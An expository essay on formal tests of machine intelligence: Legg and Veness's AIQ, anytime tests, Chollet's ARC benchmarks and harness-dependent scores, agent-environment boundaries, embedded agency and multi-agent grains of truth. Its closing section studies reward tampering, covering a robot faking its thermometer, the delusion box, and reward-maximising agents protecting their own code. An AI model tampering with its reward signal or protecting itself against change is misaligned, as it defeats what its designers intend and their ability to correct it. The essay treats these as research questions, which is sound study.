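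Sampling environments is difficult because simple ones dominate the draws. If the chance of drawing an environment halves with each bit of complexity, an environment of complexity 1 comes up in half of all draws, and the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less make up about 95 per cent. A tester who discards the repeats is left with little more than a list of environments in order of complexity.

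The length of the trials also affects scores. A thousand cycles may be enough to learn an environment of complexity 5, but in a very complex environment a brilliant agent may still score like a random one after that many cycles, because it has seen too little to find the pattern.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid calculating complexity at all. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), uses environments written in BF, a programming language with only eight instructions. They string random symbols together until they reach the one that marks the end of a program. Each extra bit halves the chance of producing a particular program, so shorter programs come up more often and the results need no further weighting. An agent's AIQ is its average total reward over the sampled programs:

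AIQ(π) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

Here V₁ is the total reward that π collects in one trial with the first program, and so on up to N programs.

In each cycle, the test writes the agent's latest and earlier actions on the program's input tape and runs the program. The first symbol of the output, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, is the reward, and the next is the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90 per cent of programs never exceeded that limit.

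One very short program reads the agent's action and writes it out twice. If the actions are the numbers 0 to 4, the reward rises with the number, and the best policy is to always choose 4. The first bit of every program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so agents that ignore their rewards get an average reward of zero, as they do on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines.

Legg and Veness considered geometric discounting but instead added up undiscounted rewards over fixed-length trials. Discounting would have given the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has learned the most. They tested six agents, listed here from lowest to highest score in trials of 100,000 cycles.

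| Agent | How it works |
|---|---|
| Random | Acts at random |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Basic Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | A more general form of Q-learning that includes Q(0) as a special case |
| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

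Random scored zero, and the other agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. The length of the trial can therefore decide which agent scores highest, as it did with the steady agent and the explorer. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score. Letting its model use more of the past seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, although the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

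The sample was less dominated by short programs than one might expect from the theoretical argument. Almost 40 per cent of the programs had 10 symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many environments with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

Legg and Veness regarded the dependence on the reference machine as perhaps the most worrying problem. Changing the number of symbols on BF's tape, or the order of reward and observation, left the results much the same. But these are variations on one machine, which they acknowledge is a single data point. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment and got similar results for the simpler agents but different ones for MC-AIXI. Contrary to the original report, the number of available actions also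 seemed to affect the results. Vadinský considers the test reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and perhaps not yet complex enough to distinguish agents clearly.

### A test that can stop at any time

AIQ compares programs, which can play 100,000 cycles, a number that would bore a person. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would also suit people, animals and anything else, at any speed or level of intelligence. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

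To make each cycle informative, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use only reward-sensitive environments, in which the agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of cycles. This condition allows doors that lock behind the agent, but not a locked room where every action gives the same reward. They do not require that agents can always recover from a mistake, because in real environments they often cannot.

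Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also drop Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward, under which the average reward per cycle shrinks towards zero as the trial gets longer. Instead, they let each reward range from −1 to 1 and require environments to be balanced, meaning that random actions earn zero on average.

In one example, a robot faces three cells, each with its own button. In every cycle, one cell holds a white ball, another a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the black ball's cell −1, and the empty cell 0. Only four arrangements occur, all equally likely. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never there.

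| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always press button 1 | 1/2 |
| Always press button 2 | −1/4 |
| Always press button 3 | −1/4 |
| Press a button at random | 0 |
| Press the button for the white ball | 1 |

An ape could take the same test with bananas as rewards, getting none for −1, one for 0 and two for 1, so a negative reward doesn't have to be a punishment.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test adapts its environments to the examinee, as some computerised tests for people do. The examiner therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how much weight to give simple and complex environments, or spend hours on environments that are far too hard or too easy. They describe versions of the test with and without physical time, and see a problem in rating a very slow agent as highly as a quick one that gets the same result.

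### People against Q-learning

The 2010 paper set out the theory. In the anYnt project, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and three colleagues then built a simplified version of the test and, in 2011, gave it to people and to a Q-learning agent. Insa Cabrera, one of these colleagues, wrote in the master's thesis *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) that the team hoped the difference between the scores would correspond to the real difference in intelligence that one would expect.

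According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than Q-learning with a simple table. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and the rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed random path. Legg and Veness suspect that such simple random patterns suit an algorithm better than a person. The Q-learning agent needs only a small table for nine states, and it makes no counting errors. Knowing about objects, tools or other people's intentions doesn't help a person, because the environments contain none of these.

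Few people would conclude from this result that humans and Q-learning are about equally intelligent, because Q-learning with a small table can do almost nothing else that people do. The result is therefore evidence that this sample of environments measures intelligence poorly. It is weaker evidence against Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers all computable environments, because the test used only a few small state machines. Legg and Hutter had already been unsure where people would rank.

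The designers had tried to avoid favouring any species, and the result shows how difficult that is. Environments that resemble the everyday world favour creatures that already know something about it. Abstract environments avoid this, but they prevent people from using the knowledge they normally rely on to learn something new.

### Skill and how it was acquired

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet emphasizes how efficiently a system acquires skills, and he makes its prior knowledge and experience part of the measurement. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

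Suppose two programs each win 90 per cent of their card games from the start of a test, one after practising for 50 games and the other after 5 million. If their policies are now identical, they have the same universal intelligence, because it depends only on what happens from the first cycle of the trial. The first program scores higher on Chollet's measure. The table of AIXI's choices, which can get almost the highest possible universal intelligence, would score low on Chollet's measure because all its skill was there from the start.

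Chollet keeps the idea that intelligence shows in an agent's success across many tasks, but an examiner can't apply his measure just by watching the agent during the test. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that did not depend on people, whereas *ARC-AGI-3*, which builds on Chollet's work, describes artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

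Nobody has a general way to measure how much a system already knows, so Chollet's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, tries to hold prior knowledge constant. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The tasks assume only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help.

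Controlling what machines had practised proved hard. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number-to-colour mapping in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This strongly suggests that its training data contained many such tasks. The foundation also believes that developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, so that the test would again measure practice rather than learning.

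### ARC-AGI-3

The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 gave the test-taker nothing to explore. The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games with several levels each and restores the full loop of actions and observations. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, sometimes as a short animation. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The game waits for each action, so quick reflexes don't help.

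The prompt for language models includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and in later levels the player has to combine what it has learned. The agent gets no running score, so the main sign of success is that a level ends.

The designers had to prevent lucky wins and games that repeated ideas. Beyond the tutorial levels, a player acting at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that solved both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They were using program length in practice to measure how much the games had in common.

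Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. Each person could try a game only once, so the results measure how people play a game the first time they see it.

The score depends on the number of actions. If the agent takes a actions to complete a level and the human baseline is h, the level score is

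(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 100 per cent. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. Later levels have more weight, and the foundation stops a language model after five times the baseline number of actions. Here is an example with five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
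| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | stopped at 200 | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 5 |

The agent completes three of the five levels but scores only (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/15 = 15 per cent for the game. If it had matched the baseline on all three, it would have scored 40 per cent.

Exploration counts against the agent because every experiment is an action, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score does not include the time and computation a system uses between actions. ARC-AGI-3 resembles Legg and Hutter's measure in this respect. The computation can be expensive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $340 per game in its best run, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

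### One model, two scores

At the March release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.50 per cent. An agent that completed only the first of five levels in every game, using twice as many actions as the baseline, would have scored 1.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, and it also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games.

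The two Astra scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game's frames to the model and the model's actions back to the game. It also affects what the model can remember. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so a record of every frame soon exceeds the amount of text a language model can process at once.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condense long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores with both harnesses at different reasoning settings.

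| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest, so memory evidently made more difference than reasoning effort. OpenAI had already found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

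Astra's score of 62.7 per cent measures how well it plays when its own notes have to serve as its memory, and is comparable with other models' scores on the Standard harness. Its score of 99.9 per cent measures Astra combined with OpenAI's memory system. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of this higher score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

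ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But people don't have to write down everything they want to remember from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter may be fairer for a comparison with people. Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could complete the games. It does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike much of the real world.

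Other harnesses contribute more of the skill themselves. In tests before the release, Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built while studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored zero both ways, so the harness's help didn't carry over. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* gives that score for Opus 5 with the company's own software, but the result is self-reported. To show how little a high score on the public games can mean, the foundation released a harness that replays recorded human games. It scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games.

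## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

GPT-6 Astra got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 depending on which memory system it could use. Which score belongs to the agent depends on whether we count the memory system as part of the agent. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't help us decide, because it takes the agent (π) and the environment (μ) as already separated.

The usual rule, from Sutton and Barto's textbook, is that anything the agent can't change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's control program can send any command to a motor, but if the motor jams, the wheel doesn't turn. The motors are therefore part of the environment. So are the cameras, the arms and the battery, which runs down whatever the program does. The agent is only the part that chooses the commands. By the same rule, an animal's muscles, bones and eyes belong to its environment.

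The rule depends on what the agent controls rather than what it knows, so a robot's motors are outside the agent even if the agent understands them perfectly. The rule also places the source of the rewards outside the agent, even when that source is inside the robot's casing, though an agent may find ways to interfere with it.

Suppose two warehouse robots run the same program and get a reward of 1 for each box they lift. One has a strong arm and lifts nine boxes out of ten, while the other has a weak arm and lifts three. By Sutton and Barto's rule, the robots are one agent in two environments, and the strong arm makes its environment easier. If we draw the line around the whole robot instead, there are two agents in one environment, and the stronger robot is better at achieving its goal. Legg and Hutter's informal definition would allow either reading, since strength is also an ability to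 achieve goals. Sutton and Barto's rule keeps strength out of the score, which fits ordinary usage, since we don't say people become less intelligent when they take off their glasses.

Applied strictly, however, the rule puts almost all of the agent in the environment. Memory chips fail and processors overheat, so a program can't change even its own memory entirely at will. In practice, researchers draw the line wherever it is convenient, usually where the program receives and returns numbers. Sutton and Barto accept that the line depends on the purpose. A complicated robot, for example, may contain several agents, and the decisions of a high-level agent may form part of the situation a lower-level agent faces.

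### One system, two descriptions

Programs that play Atari games usually shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that this step can count as part of either the environment or the agent without changing what the system does.

In a variation on one of Jiang's examples, a program receives one of two pictures with equal probability. It earns a reward of 1 by pressing button 1 for the first picture or button 2 for the second. Shrinking the pictures removes the only detail that distinguishes them, so the program then earns the reward half the time.

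| Shrinking belongs to | The agent receives | Best possible average | This program's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | The same blurred picture every time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent | Two different pictures | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the program plays perfectly in a game where no player could do well, whereas in the second it perceives only part of an easy game.

Jiang notes that a fixed policy's expected total reward from the start does not depend on where the boundary is drawn, because anyone can estimate it by running the system and adding up the rewards. The boundary does affect the best achievable reward, the best policy and the value of each state. It can also affect what theorists can prove. In Jiang's example, which has only one action, a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under one description of the system but only −0.5 under the other,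 although the rewards are never negative.

Legg and Hutter's score uses the rewards an agent collects, so in a single environment it doesn't matter where we draw the line between agent and environment. It does matter when they add up results from many environments, because a component of the agent goes with it into every environment, while a component of one environment affects only the result there. If shrinking images is part of the agent, it handicaps the agent wherever small details count.

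The boundary between agent and environment can also lie inside the computer. A computer game's random numbers usually come from a generator that follows fixed rules, so an agent that could see the generator's state could predict them all. Some planning programs come close to this by copying the game's entire memory and trying out moves in the copy. Jiang shows that the best player with such access can be useless as a teacher. Suppose the generator decides which of two identical doors hides a prize. The planner always opens the door with the prize, but a learner that sees only the doors can't find any pattern in the planner's choices.

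### Four judgements about agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that drawing the boundary is only one of several choices people make when they call something an agent. Following work in biology and philosophy, they list four conditions for an agent: it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

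The boundary between agent and environment can depend on the activity. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person wields a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What is an agent?* also notes that either boundary is plausible.

The source of an action depends on which causes we consider. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we trace the fall to the ball and its operator, but we trace the flapping of a bird's wings no further than the bird. Using a causal model with different variables, we might identify a different source or none.

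Goals are even less definite. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. If every reward is zero, all behaviour is optimal, so that reward function is consistent with anything a system does. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations or, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed, asking whether it is useful to describe the system as having a goal.

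Whether a policy adapts depends on whether adapting means changing its output or changing its rule. A policy that heats a cold room and cools a hot one changes its output with the temperature but always follows the same rule.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Its four parts are not equally strong. One objection to the part about the boundary is that a person and a person with a stick are two different things, so it is unsurprising if their properties differ. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. The argument about goals is better, but they go too far in calling the choice of reference point arbitrary. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds no predictions to those we get from gravity, whereas saying that a chess program is trying to win lets us predict moves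 that few people could work out from its code. Some reference points are therefore more useful than others, and Abel and colleagues say it is still unclear how to choose among them.

Legg and Hutter avoid most of these questions by stipulation. The tester fixes the actions, percepts and rewards, and the formula scores whatever chooses the actions. The scores are therefore relative to the frame the tester sets, just as speeds are relative to a frame of reference. People who agree on the frame can measure a speed without dispute, but problems arise when somebody compares scores from different frames.

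### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes using experiments to identify agents. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter can change the ice or the usual place of the cheese, give the mouse time to learn about the change, and see whether its choice changes.

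| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | After choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

If the mouse follows the last column, its choice is a decision and the mouse is an agent. To identify its goal, the experimenter can then arrange for the mouse to get the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

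A thermostat fails this test. If its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Anyone scoring a language model must also choose between the trained model and the system that trains it.

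Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change and always break ties between equally good policies in the same way. Only decisions may adapt for the sake of their consequences. The experimenter must be able to change how each variable depends on its causes, in a way the agents can notice. Separate agents must also have separate goals. If a person and a robot work towards the same goal, the procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent.

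The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position looks like its goal. Another example is a learning system with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, while a coarser model contains only one, and Kenton and colleagues consider both accurate. They acknowledge that the classification is relative to a frame, and Abel and colleagues cite them for this, so the two positions are compatible. The causal approach adds that once researchers agree on a list of variables and on how to change them, identifying the agents is an empirical question.

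### An agent that nothing can damage

In Legg and Hutter's framework, only actions and percepts cross the boundary between agent and environment, wherever we draw it. The environment can't change the agent's policy, π, so the agent can't be injured, reprogrammed or switched off. If a robot drops a weight on its own computer, the worst that can follow in the formula is a run of bad percepts. The agent's thinking also takes no time or energy from the environment.

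In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) compare this to dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. They warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory or computer. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to make such commonly alleged failures of AIXI precise and to prove that they occur. They focus on a variant of AIXI that treats both its actions and its percepts as part of a sequence to predict.

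A modest correction is to separate the program from the machine that runs it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, defines the value of a program l running on a machine M in an environment E. Suppose one program catches 95 per cent of falling balls but needs 200 steps of computation, while another catches 70 per cent and needs 20. If the machine completes only 100 steps before the ball lands, the first program catches nothing and the second is better, but on a machine ten times as fast the first is better. This definition accounts for limits on time and memory, but the environment still cannot alter the program.

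Orseau and Ring remove the separation between agent and environment in two stages. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read and rewrite them, while an outside computer with unlimited power still runs the code. In the ordinary framework, two agents that always act alike get the same rewards. Once the environment can read the code, it can give zero reward to any agent with one particular code and full reward to all others, even those that act the same way. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

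In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. Let πₜ stand for everything in the agent's part of the world at step t, including its program and its memories. The value of what has happened before step t is then

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

where the sum covers everything that πₜ could be. The function ρ is the environment, which gives the probability of each possible πₜ. The utility function u gives a number from 0 to 1 to the course of events so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1. The most intelligent agent is the π₁ with the highest value among all those no longer than a fixed number of bits. Orseau and Ring think of this limit as the longest initial program that we, as programmers, are prepared to write.

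Legg and Hutter's framework multiplies probabilities from the environment μ and the agent π in turn, but here they all come from the environment ρ. The agent has no separate actions, because whatever it does is part of what the environment does. Only the agent's initial program is left to choose.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a certain pattern, its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards, and moving patterns from outside can destroy it. Suppose a bare heart survives each step with probability 0.9, and one behind a wall of cells with probability 0.99. The bare heart lasts 9 further steps on average and the walled one 99, so the wall is worth having if the limit on the initial program leaves room for it.

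The agent may soon drift away from its original square or blend into the cells around it. From then on, πₜ is just the region of the world that the utility function depends on. Orseau and Ring see this as an advantage, because it lets them ask what makes something the same agent over time and what it would mean for an agent to die.

The formula has weaknesses as a measure of intelligence. If nothing dangerous ever comes near, a heart that does nothing scores as well as one with elaborate defences. The score therefore depends heavily on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about the ρ of our own universe. They also concede that hiding the exchange of actions and percepts makes it harder to reason about what an agent does. Legg and Hutter's version leaves out more of the physical world, but a tester can at least see where the agent is.

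Other researchers have concentrated on how an agent inside the world could reason at all. Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, distinguishes two problems. The agent has to infer from its sensory data a universe that contains and computes it, and it has to achieve complex goals in that universe. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, informally surveys the obstacles. The agent is smaller than the world, so it can't contain a complete model of the world. It can't simply work out what the world would return for each possible action, because the process that chooses the action is part of that world. It may also modify itself or build successors, and it consists of parts that can work against each other. AIXI has none of these problems because it is outside the world and can consider complete descriptions of it.

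### Environments with other agents in them

Legg and Hutter's framework needs no special treatment for other agents, because for any one player, the opponents and the rules of the game together make up a single environment μ. This holds even if an opponent learns, because μ can depend on the whole history of the interaction. The difficulty is that the player's list of hypotheses may not include an environment with that opponent.

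AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so the environments it considers don't include one that contains a second AIXI. The formula for universal intelligence doesn't include such an environment either. Smaller Bayesian agents have the same problem. A Bayesian agent has to work out the consequences of all its hypotheses together, which usually makes it more complex than any one of them, so its hypotheses don't include an opponent as complex as itself.

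*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until the player defects against them, and then defect forever. A player whose opponent will defect from round 10 should defect from round 9. This is another policy of the same kind, so each player's best policy is among those the other considers possible.

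Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. If we now add it to the list, the best policy may no longer be on the list. One reason is that a patient player whose opponent has just defected may want to cooperate anyway, to find out whether the opponent will forgive, and no policy on the list does that. Adding that best policy to the list changes which policy is best, and so on.

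In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players whose lists do include each other's actual policies, a condition they called a "grain of truth". If each player gives the other's policy some probability, and both know the game, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing policy alone. For over 20 years, researchers knew only small classes of policies that met the grain of truth condition.

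Leike and colleagues found a large one using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" Programs can consult the oracle even about themselves. This seems to lead to a paradox, because a program could check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then output the other. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering such a program at random, with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and when the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer.

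The class consists of all policies that a program can compute with access to the oracle. It contains every ordinary computable policy and the best policy for a Bayesian agent that considers the entire class. Two such agents can therefore include each other among their hypotheses. A program can make guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, but no program can compute those answers exactly, and nobody can tell how close the guesses have come.

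An agent that includes its actual opponent among the possibilities it considers can still play badly if it doesn't know the game. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if they match, and player 2 wins otherwise. Leike and colleagues give both players dogmatic priors, the kind that can stop AIXI from exploring, so each expects any change of policy to be disastrous. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing policy while the other kept theirs.

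Thompson sampling solves this problem too. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use it with this class, each player's probability of playing a nearly best response approaches 1 in any computable game, even if nobody knows the rules at the start. The guarantee covers only situations that arise during play, since the players can't learn about parts of the game they never visit.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, complete the argument in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They say that the 2016 paper neither stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly, because it concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. They prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over the class approach an approximate equilibrium in known repeated games.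 This holds even in games like matching pennies, where equilibrium requires players to randomise but nothing requires a Bayesian player to do so. They also use the oracle to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a broader theory on such self-prediction, with agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they try to predict.

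These results show that agents of equal power can hold consistent beliefs about each other, which had been in doubt. They describe real opponents less well, because all the players have to rely on the same oracle, which in effect fixes one consistent set of mutual expectations for everyone. Two strangers playing a game would first have to arrive at such a set by themselves.

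## When the agent can alter its own reward signal

Legg and Hutter placed the source of rewards outside the agent because an agent in full control of its rewards could always give itself the maximum, which would make the framework meaningless. They can stipulate that separation in the mathematics, but in a real machine the reward has to reach the agent through physical parts such as a sensor, a wire and a memory chip. An agent that can act on the world may be able to act on those parts too.

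In the living room, the rewards come from a thermometer and a list that assigns 1 to warm, 0.3 to hot and 0 to cold. Suppose the agent is a robot that can also put the thermometer in a cup of lukewarm water. If it does this first, the next five percepts are all "warm", and it collects a total reward of 5 over six percepts while the room stays cold. The most it can collect by using the heater is 3.6.

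The robot that uses the cup is more successful by Legg and Hutter's formula. A room with a cup of water is a computable environment like any other (if its total reward is bounded), and V(π, μ) adds up the rewards that arrive, whatever produced them. AIXI maximises the same total, so it would use the cup once it assigned a high enough probability to this working. According to *Delusion Box*, an online reference entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

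### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), published a year before they moved the whole agent into its environment, studies an agent that can rewrite its own percepts. It splits the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which every percept passes through on its way to the agent. Each action has two parts. One goes to the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box runs on the percepts. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, and the agent has to discover it by exploring.

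They considered four agents, all variants of AIXI that differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | High rewards | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next percept | Yes, to make its percepts predictable |
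| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because the box hides the inner environment |

The reward-maximising agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward per cycle it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p per cycle. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), because the agent can get at most the full reward of 1 per cycle if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower values of p. In the living room, working the heater earns 0.65 per cycle in the long run, so the threshold is about 74 per cent.

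The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes 10 steps and faking the right observations takes 3, the box is better once p exceeds 2³/2¹⁰, which is less than 1 per cent.

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it can't learn anything new from percepts that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But this way of avoiding delusion seems to have a serious drawback, because keeping the living room warm isn't one of the agent's goals and nobody could use rewards to make it one.

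Legg and Hutter compare an agent that rewards itself to a person taking drugs. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-maximising agent can still reason and observe the world, because it has to falsify only its reward. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

An agent that uses the box may still act to protect its own code. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite that code, so the agent can lose its supply of reward. In one special case they describe, the only possible change turns the agent into a simpleton that always receives zero reward. A reward-maximising agent that already knows its environment then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code. They expect something similar to hold more generally, but much of their support for this is informal argument rather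 than proof.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that a box exists. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for a way to alter its reward signal, because it cannot determine from its data whether its goal is the intended outcome or the signal itself. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

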